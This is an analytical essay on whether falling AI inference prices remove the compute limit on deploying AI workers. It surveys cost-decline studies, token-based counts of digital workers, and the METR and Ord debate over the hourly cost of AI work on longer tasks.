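# Do falling inference costs remove the compute limit on AI workers?

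## What would it take for cheap inference to remove the compute limit?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, while training is the computation that creates the model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and most companies that sell access to them charge by the million tokens. A chatbot's short reply takes a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models take many more because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. So do agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Inference runs on specialised chips, and inference capacity is the maximum number of tokens per second that a given stock of chips can produce from a given model.

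An AI worker is an amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work as one human employee. The case for thinking that computing power will not limit the number of AI workers starts from prices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025, in a passage that *What if AGI is Free?* (2025) reproduces, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. The full argument needs three premises:

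1. The price of a fixed level of performance falls fast.
2. An AI worker needs only a fixed level of performance. A model good enough to process insurance claims this year will still be good enough in five years.
3. As the price falls, the cost of each AI worker and the number of chips it occupies shrink in step.

Conclusion: after some years, neither money nor chips limits how many AI workers anyone can deploy.

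The first premise can be checked by measurement, and the measured declines in inference costs are large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites falls of roughly 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Claims processing may keep needing the same level of capability, but in plenty of other work the advantage goes to whoever has the best engineer or analyst. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes Gundlach and colleagues as saying that a fixed capability gets dramatically cheaper, while performance at the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, requires more and more spending. Some buyers do keep moving to the best models. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, report that Anthropic cut the list price of its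 top model, Opus, to a third of what it had been, yet its average revenue per token rose because most of the volume moved to Opus from the cheaper Sonnet. Customers who always trade up don't get the saving described in the first premise.

The core of the third premise is sound. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes this as f(T, I) = g(T) · I, where f is output, T is the computing power (compute) used for training and I is the compute used for inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles the number of copies and the work they do. Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the amount needed for inference, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that using ten times the training compute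 cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance about tenfold, though this tradeoff works only over a few orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to inference efficiency.

A lower price does not always mean fewer chips per worker. If a better algorithm gets the same result from less computation, chips already in data centres can run more workers. If newer chips compute more cheaply, the gain is limited to those chips. If a provider cuts its profit margin, the price falls but each chip produces no more tokens. Production costs can also fall without an equal fall in price. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 38% and, within the year, at over 70%, so a good part of the fall in production costs never reached customers.

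### Affordability and quantity

The compute limit has two parts, affordability and quantity. To remove it, the inference for a piece of work must cost less than a human would earn for doing it, and there must be enough chips to run very many AI workers at once.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses much the same data to estimate the cost of AI work and how much of it the world's chips could supply, and finds that the work was cheap but the supply was small. On software tasks that models could complete reliably, they did so for less than 10% of an engineer's cost. From the price of tokens and the rental cost of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, Milkweed estimated that half an hour of chip time does an hour of expert work. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them had run inference, they would have supplied 8 million hours of work per hour, equivalent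 to around 1% of the world's roughly one billion human knowledge workers. Chips run day and night while employees work about 40 hours a week, so a fairer figure is nearer 3%.

Milkweed then applies the falling-cost argument. If inference costs drop tenfold a year, 1% in 2025 becomes 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The projection treats price and chip time as equivalent. The third premise depends on this equivalence, which can fail when profit margins change.

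AI workers will not stay cheap while chips are scarce. If an AI worker costs a tenth as much as a human, employers will want far more of them than exist and will bid against each other for the chips. Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2026 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that if one H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate. At that rent, the AI engineer would cost about as much as the human one. Ten million extra engineers could reduce what an engineer is worth, and the rent with it. Patel doubts this, by analogy with skilled immigration, which economists generally think does not lower wages in the long run, but he grants that such a large, fast increase in workers may not follow that pattern.

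Chips can still run out even when a task is very cheap. Nishball and colleagues describe work that once cost thousands of dollars in staff time and now costs a few dollars in tokens, yet they expect demand for tokens to far exceed supply for the foreseeable future. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also finds demand growing much faster than supply.

### Four measures of cost

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is getting cheaper comes from people measuring different things.

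- Price per token is what a provider charges for a million tokens, whatever the model achieves with them.
- Price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set benchmark score.
- Cost per task is the number of tokens a task uses multiplied by their price.
- The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by what a human would earn for doing it.

METR gives the last of these a precise form. For a given target score on a task, the cost ratio is x_A / x_H, where x_A is the least spending at which the model reaches that score and x_H is the least at which a human does. (METR uses the inverse, so that higher is better.) Since agents often fail, METR also discusses the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it works. A $3 attempt that works half the time costs $6 per success, provided that checking which attempts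 worked costs little.

Even the price per token depends on how a model is used. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, but Nishball and colleagues estimate that agentic work on it cost about $0.99 per million. In their use, an agent read about 300 tokens for each one it wrote, and over 90% of the tokens it read were text the system had already processed and stored, for which Anthropic charges $0.50 per million.

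The measures can diverge widely. Suppose a new model costs a fifth as much per token as the old one, uses 20 times as many tokens per task, and handles tasks that take a human eight times as long as the old model's tasks.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | 5x lower |
| Tokens per task | 200,000 | 4 million | 20x higher |
| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8x longer |
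| Cost per task | $2 | $8 | 4x higher |
| Cost per human-hour of work | $2 | $1 | halved |
| Cost ratio at a wage of $50 an hour | 4% | 2% | halved |
| Tokens per human-hour of work | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.5x higher |

In the table, the cost per task rises fourfold, but the cost relative to human wages halves. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses the cost per human-hour and points out that its trend depends on whether spending or task length grows faster. If both triple each year, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. Which of the two has grown faster is disputed. The table also doesn't show the price at fixed performance. The original one-hour task could now cost a few cents.

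In the last row, an hour of work takes 2.5 times as many tokens as before, so the number of workers depends on why the price fell. If the whole price cut came from getting five times as many tokens out of each chip, the same chips run twice as many workers. If it came out of the provider's margin, they run 60% fewer, even though each worker costs half as much.

Real prices can also differ less per problem than per token. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Nishball and colleagues' article, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model may cost five times as much per token as Opus, but that Mythos makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens.

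### Counting AI workers

The usual estimate of quantity is a single division:

AI workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one human working day

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI applied this fraction to OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated the numerator, tokens per day, in two ways. The first started from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. Inference achieves only 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed, so these could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from use. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from developers' software, make some 20 trillion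 tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion.

The denominator, the number of tokens a worker needs per day, was also estimated in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one token of human thought is equivalent to one GPT-5 token, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. Nobody knows whether they are equivalent, so Epoch AI also used METR's software tasks, which have records of how long people take. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

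At $10 per million tokens, the one-hour task costs $1 to $10, while an engineer would earn $50 to $100 for it. The AI is much cheaper, but OpenAI's entire inference capacity would support only 7 million AI workers, less than 1% of the world's workforce. Running them would leave no capacity for ChatGPT users.

An older method compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day amount to only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. The brain-based figure also assumes that each worker runs 24 hours a day; with an eight-hour day it would be nearer 350,000. Both figures are far below 7 million, almost entirely because this method assumes each worker needs much more computation. To get 100,000 workers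 from 19 trillion tokens, each worker would have to use 190 million tokens a day, nearly 800 times the figure based on thinking speed.

Outsiders can check the formula's numerator, total tokens, against chip sales and user numbers, but they have no similar check on its denominator, tokens per unit of useful work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* identifies the denominator as the less-measured variable on which its projections depend, and other estimates support this. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used the same formula with 10¹³ tokens a day for OpenAI and 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, and estimated 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumed 57.6 million output tokens a month per worker, or nearly 3 million per working day, and estimated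 6.8 million AI workers worldwide.

The 500,000 tokens in Chan and colleagues' estimate come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents worked for up to eight hours, and cover only what the agents wrote. According to the passage that Milkweed quotes from the RE-Bench paper, the agents also read about 29 million tokens per run. Reading a token takes less chip time than writing one, but it still takes some. An agent's eight-hour run also may not match a researcher's eight-hour day. METR, citing the same benchmark, draws agents' scores levelling off sooner than humans' as spending increases. Both points suggest that 20 million is too high.

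All of these counts apply only to tasks that AI can already do. If no amount of inference can complete a task, the number of AI workers for that task is zero, however cheap tokens become. Epoch AI states that 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million jobs, because most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't. The brain-based figure still has some use for tasks that no model can yet do, since they have no token counts, unlike tasks such as debugging. The first models to do them may need far more compute than GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

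Going from 7 million AI workers to a billion, roughly the number of human knowledge workers, would take a 140-fold increase. Starting from the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it would take a 2,500-fold increase, and from the top, little more than a threefold one. If the number of AI workers grew tenfold a year, these increases would take about two years, three and a half years and six months respectively. The AI Corner's summary of a 2026 conversation between Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes growth at about that rate, with OpenAI going from 10 million AI workers to 100 million and then a billion in successive years. But the calculation multiplies a fourfold to fivefold yearly growth in compute by a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. On those numbers, cheaper inference supplies less than half of the growth, and the rest has to come from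 more and better chips.

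## How fast does the price of a given level of performance fall, and why?

Published estimates of the price decline range from about fivefold to 900-fold a year. The studies use similar price lists, so most of the disagreement comes from how they choose models and whether they count the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token.

### Three measurements

The simplest way to measure the fall is to fix a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it each month. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall,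 or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or twelvefold a year.

Appenzeller calls his method far from perfect. Developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose. For some models, he could find only scores from tests that gave the model a few solved examples first. His search also covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models, so it may have missed cheaper ones. He has no doubt that the price has fallen by an order of magnitude a year so far, but thinks the decline may slow.

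In March 2025 Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, maths, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. For each threshold, such as GPT-4's score, it listed every model that reached the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date, which assumes that the price falls by a constant percentage each year. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate many more tokens per answer, so price per token understates the cost of using them.

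Judging by Epoch AI's fitted prices, the 900-fold figure is the trend for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and is based on four models released over seven months, from May to December 2024. In that time the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The ninefold figure, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, covers 19 months. Epoch AI notes that the fastest falls all began after January 2024 and may not last.

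Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Extra tokens count against a model on this measure, so reasoning models can stay in. Their regression is

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which makes the step from 90% to 95% count for more than the step from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which cost changes among models with the same score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition maths problems in the style of the AIME, an American school contest.

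Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI. They account for the number of tokens each model uses, they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The larger sample matters because a single cheap release can greatly change a trend fitted to four models. Counting tokens matters mainly for reasoning models. When Epoch AI recalculated six of its own trends by total cost, the largest change was in a trend whose rate of decline fell from 400-fold a year to 200-fold.

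The timing explanation is harder to accept as it stands. Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it excluded data from before 2024, so prices fell more slowly in the earlier years. If timing explains the gap, the decline must have slowed after Epoch AI's data ended in February 2025. There is some sign that it did. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues already saw the overall trend slowing towards the rate for freely available models. An index of model quality per dollar in Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) rose about fourfold during 2024 and by under 4% over the following year.

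The rate of decline also varies widely around the average, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A business that wants last year's best performance will see a much larger saving than one that already uses a small, basic model.

Du sorted models by list price and found that token prices halve every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, with no steady fall in the flagship tier. The models in each tier improve over time, so these figures don't measure price at fixed performance. The tiers are also price bands, so a model whose price falls far enough moves to the tier below, which limits the fall that can be measured within a tier. The cost of running the best available model has been rising.

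### From prices to computation

The number of AI workers depends on how much computation a given result takes. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to estimate how fast that amount is falling. Developers publish these models' trained parameters, so any company can run them and sell access, and competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Dividing their price trend by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the fall in computation needed for the same result. Dividing the price trend for all models by the open-weight trend gives a rough estimate of how much shrinking profit margins contribute.

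| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Thinner margins (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The two benchmarks give very different figures for all models but nearly the same one for algorithmic efficiency, about threefold a year. That agreement is reassuring, but the 90% intervals are wide, from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs drop by 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite gives 30% as the improvement in performance per dollar. If the title is right, algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year.

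The choice of models matters more. When the sample includes every open-weight model, even those that were never good value, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues think the restricted sample is more relevant because buyers pick the cheapest adequate model, and that seems right for someone deploying AI workers. But the threefold figure therefore describes the best-value models rather than the typical one.

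Their earlier post found a similar range using the prices that providers charged in mid-2025 for both old and new models. These models all ran on current chips, so no hardware adjustment was necessary. Prices for open-weight models fell between 3- and 12-fold a year, depending on the method. The price of reading tokens fell almost twice as fast as the price of writing them, which helps agents, since they read far more than they write.

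A threefold yearly gain is much slower than the tenfold gain in Milkweed's projection. On a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI work would grow from 1% of human knowledge work to 100% in a little over four years at the threefold rate, instead of two, though new chips would shorten that.

### What makes inference cheaper

To write one token, a chip must fetch every active parameter of the model from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. Gundlach and colleagues therefore sort the technical gains into those that reduce the number of active parameters needed for the same quality and those that lower the cost of each parameter.

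The most direct way to use fewer parameters is to train a smaller model on more data. Developers now train small models on far more text than researchers once considered optimal. In Appenzeller's main comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion. The difference in size alone accounts for a 58-fold fall in price, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 17. Another 58-fold reduction in size would require a model of about 50 million parameters to match GPT-3. The savings on inference also have to cover the cost of the extra training.

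Distillation also produces smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why costs fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the bottom one. They can't say how much it contributed, because companies rarely publish figures on inference efficiency. Distillation's main limit is that somebody must first train a large model at full cost and run it to produce the examples the small one learns from. It therefore makes an existing level of performance cheaper but does much less for the next one.

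A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts, or experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving. That is an upper bound, because an ordinary model would probably need fewer than 671 billion parameters to perform as well. The provider must also keep every expert in memory, even the idle ones. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, this design is cheaper at higher levels of accuracy, but ordinary models are cheaper at the lowest. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size, and note that routing and communication between chips add to the cost.

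Quantization lowers the cost of each parameter by storing it in fewer bits. Appenzeller expected the move from 16 bits to 4 to yield at least a fourfold gain, because each parameter takes up a quarter of the memory and the arithmetic is simpler. The full gain requires chips built for 4-bit arithmetic, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 4 bits can represent 16, 2 bits four, and 1 bit two, so developers can halve the number of bits only twice more, with coarser rounding each time. If the move to 4 bits takes three years, a fourfold gain contributes a factor of 1.6 a year to the trend during that time and nothing afterward. Appenzeller also considers further rapid progress in quantization less certain.

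Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens and the large model to check them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies that token itself. This is faster because the large model fetches its parameters once per check instead of once for every token. Suppose the draft is four tokens long and each token has an 80% chance of passing. The large model then produces (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4, tokens per pass on average. However long the draft is, this average cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. The actual reduction in computing time is smaller, because the draft model takes time to run, and on a chip that is already busy with many users the checking competes with other work.

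Better serving software gets more out of the same chips. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite production kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. This helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and separate experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Inference runs at 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed, so perfect software would give a one-time gain of between 3-fold and 20-fold.

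Better chips help a provider only once it buys them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they cut the price of a given level of performance by a factor of about 1.4 a year, while Du estimates that they contribute almost nothing.

Margins can shrink faster than any technical cost, but only until the price reaches the cost of production. Du says serious price competition began in May 2024, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million tokens read and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as proof that the high price of reasoning came from market power, though part of the gap may reflect DeepSeek's more economical design.

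It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a price cut comes from greater efficiency or lower margins. In July 2026, three weeks after launching the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80% and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. OpenAI attributes both cuts to efficiency. A 20% saving like the one from the kernel work would account for Terra's cut, but only a small part of Luna's. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In August, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, the largest of the three, by 20% for the tokens it reads and by a third for the tokens it writes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this promotional pricing, guaranteed only until 21 November, so the cut looks more like a decision about margins than a result of lower costs.

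### Do equal scores mean equal work?

All three studies treat models with the same score as interchangeable. Epoch AI warns that developers may train on benchmark questions or tailor their training to the tests, which raises scores without making a model more useful. It adds that tailoring seems to have become more common since 2024, when it also measured the fastest price falls. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, is the last and cheapest entry in 9 of Epoch AI's 21 price trends. If Phi 4's scores overstate how useful it is, those nine trends overstate how fast the price of equally useful models fell.

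Chatbot Arena, one of the six benchmarks, offers a partial check based on people's judgements. Users compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. Based on Epoch AI's fitted prices, the cost of a given Arena rating fell about 10- to 245-fold a year, similar to the fall for exam scores. So the cheaper models do satisfy people in conversation, though satisfying people in conversation is still far from doing a day's work.

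The benchmark closest to paid work in these studies is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs that users reported in real software projects. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given score on it falls 4.7-fold a year, but they have only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so these data can't rule out that the price of fixing a bug stayed flat. An employer would want to know what each acceptable result costs when the old model and the cheap new one do the same jobs, but none of the three studies measured that.

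### Cheaper models in 2026

Prices have kept falling, and AI companies now base their comparisons partly on tests of professional work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, including changes in token use, which is above the average in *The Price of Progress* but below its figure for the highest scores. OpenAI also reports that Luna beat Anthropic's much larger Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at nearly 99% lower cost. Companies tend to choose comparisons that flatter their own models, but it is hard to doubt that prices are falling.

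OpenAI released Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, in September. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that it costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and that it scores higher than the model it replaced. GPT-5.6 Luna first cost $1 and $6, before the July cut. The price of OpenAI's cheapest tier thus fell at least tenfold in about eleven weeks.

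The gap is smaller near the frontier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from September 2026, on agentic coding, computer use and professional work. Sol came out within three months of Astra and costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a fifth of Astra's prices. Its price for text already processed and stored, which makes up most of what an agent reads, is a tenth of Astra's. But these aren't prices for matching Astra's performance, because Sol falls just short of it and the last few points of performance are the expensive ones.

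Anthropic's small models give a cleaner comparison over a year. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Anthropic, October 2025) set the price at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. In October 2026, Haiku 5.5 launched at $0.10 and $0.50, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes it as the company's cheapest and most capable small model yet. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same text comes to about 1.25 times as many tokens as before, so the price of processing it fell about eightfold rather than tenfold. Haiku 5.5 prompts of over 100,000 tokens cost five times the basic rate, so their price fell only twofold, or about 1.6-fold after allowing for the extra tokens.

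*Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that prompts below that limit made up about 90% of earlier requests, but puts the overall saving at around 75%. If short prompts became 90% cheaper and long ones 50% cheaper, a 75% saving implies that the longest tenth of requests accounted for nearly 40% of spending. Agents that carry a long record of their work from step to step send many long requests, so their costs fall by much less than the headline price.

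## Does an hour of AI work get cheaper as tasks get longer?

Last year's best performance is now cheap to buy, but the best available model has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Both can happen when the amount of inference needed to set a record grows faster than the price of inference falls. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes 100 times as much of it, setting a record costs ten times as much.

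Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. They fitted scores against time alone, then against time and cost together. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain (on the logit scale) was 1.30 before adjusting for cost and 0.68 after, so about half the progress was associated with spending more. The adjustment made less difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the yearly gain fell from 1.10 to 0.89, and on competition maths, where it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. They suggest that those two benchmarks benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run.

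The data on record-holders cover only five to seven models per benchmark. Adjusting for cost did not change the trend among the seven on GPQA Diamond. Costs also vary widely. Among models that were ever the best value, the median cost of running all of GPQA Diamond was 8 cents, while OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. To tell whether such costs are high or low, we need to know what a person would charge for the same work.

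### Ord's hourly rate

METR's main measure of AI progress, the time horizon, makes that comparison possible. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. When METR tested GPT-5, it published a chart of how the time horizons of several models grew with the amount each could spend per task. Ord used this chart to estimate an hourly cost for each model. If h(b) is the horizon a model reaches with a budget of b dollars per task, then

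hourly cost = b / h(b)

An eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task when a human does it, so the hourly cost is roughly constant. For models, the curve of time horizon against spending flattens out. Ord marked two points on each model's curve. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest, and spending 1% more extends the horizon by exactly 1%. At the "saturation point", extending the horizon by 1% takes 10% more spending. Ord calls the second threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it is closer to what METR's headline figures measure, since METR allows spending to rise until performance stops improving.

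At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3. The human engineer cost $120 an hour. The models' hourly cost was far higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

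At both points on the curve, models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in spending. If so, models will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use them for such tasks.

Ord doubts the data because OpenAI's reasoning models looked surprisingly expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI, and METR had estimated their costs from the prices of an older model, o1. Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower. Even a threefold correction would cut o3's cost to about $117 an hour, just under the engineer's rate. The chart also covered few models, and Ord compared their hourly costs with their horizons rather than their release dates, so the claim that costs are rising over time is an inference. In a later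 discussion, Ord said that the data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

### Larger tasks or more effort

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two reasons why the cost of using a model for a task may rise. The task may be larger, in which case a human would also charge more for it, or the model may cost more relative to what a human would charge. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomical.

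Greenblatt expects the cost of AI work to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further progress becomes much more expensive. With a better model, that point comes at a longer task length. Work by McFadyen and colleagues, which METR quotes, supports this view. They found that the gains between generations of models came mainly from completing more tasks, and more reliably, rather than from using less compute on each.

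The increase on GPQA Diamond is closer to the second kind. Its questions don't get longer from year to year, so a higher bill means the same test costs more to run, though the extra correct answers are presumably to the harder questions. METR's tasks range from minutes to many hours, so a rising bill for them may just reflect longer tasks.

Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves is even better than Greenblatt supposes, with some horizons growing as roughly the fifth power of spending, but that the sweet spots and saturation points could still be getting more expensive per hour. Greenblatt pointed out that METR had drawn the curves by cutting runs off at different costs. An agent that saves its answer for the end will do badly on a small budget, even if it could have finished sooner had it known the limit. Ord accepted this, so the curves probably overstate what an agent that tries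 to limit its costs would need to spend.

### The cost of successful runs

In 2026 Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research used METR's public data to estimate the cost of individual AI runs as a share of what a human would be paid for the same task. For each model, Woodruff looked at successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The typical share was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, the share was also no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

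Woodruff then tested whether progress depends on lavish spending by imposing a limit. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(within budget, given success) ≥ 50%

When AI spending was capped at between 1/4 and 1/32 of human pay, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. If human pay is $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour of human work. A cap that tight should have slowed the trend if rising cost ratios had been driving it. The tighter caps excluded some models, so the trends under them are based on fewer data points.

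Woodruff argues that Ord's figures are much higher because Ord divided the cost of very long tasks by a shorter horizon. METR calculates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so an expensive success on a ten-hour task raises even a two-hour horizon. For GPT-5, most of the improvement from budgets above $10 came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Suppose a model does four-hour tasks for $12 each, or $3 an hour, and needs those successes to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $12 by 1.6 and gets $7.50 an hour, even though the tasks cost $3 an hour.

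GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10 per task. Woodruff found that, across the models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs. An error that varies this much between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one. Even by Ord's method, Woodruff's price data gave only $5 to $59 an hour, so the finding that some models cost more than an engineer doesn't hold with better price data.

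In January, Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argued that AI was on its way to becoming uneconomical. In July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he largely withdrew that claim because of this analysis, while noting that it was only one analysis of one benchmark. He also points out that if a model costs 3% of human pay, a company could let it think for about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. That would be a one-time gain, and possibly a small one, since returns to longer thinking diminish.

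However, if the longest tasks that models can do always cost 3% of human pay, an hour of that work will cost about $3.60 both this year and next, no matter how fast the price of older abilities falls. If chip rents and profit margins also stay the same, each AI worker doing these tasks will need as many chips as before. Cheaper inference then lets the same chips run more workers on last year's tasks, but running more workers on the newest tasks requires more chips.

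### Failures, checking and experiments

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. When Woodruff included failures, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which cost a lot to run even when they fail, and hardly changed for most other models. But an employer's total bill depends on the average cost, which a few very expensive failures can raise without moving the median much. In a bad case for GPT-5, half its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks would succeed at $1.29 each and the rest would each use up a $10 budget. Each success would then cost $11.29, which is still only about 6% of an engineer's pay for a 90-minute task.

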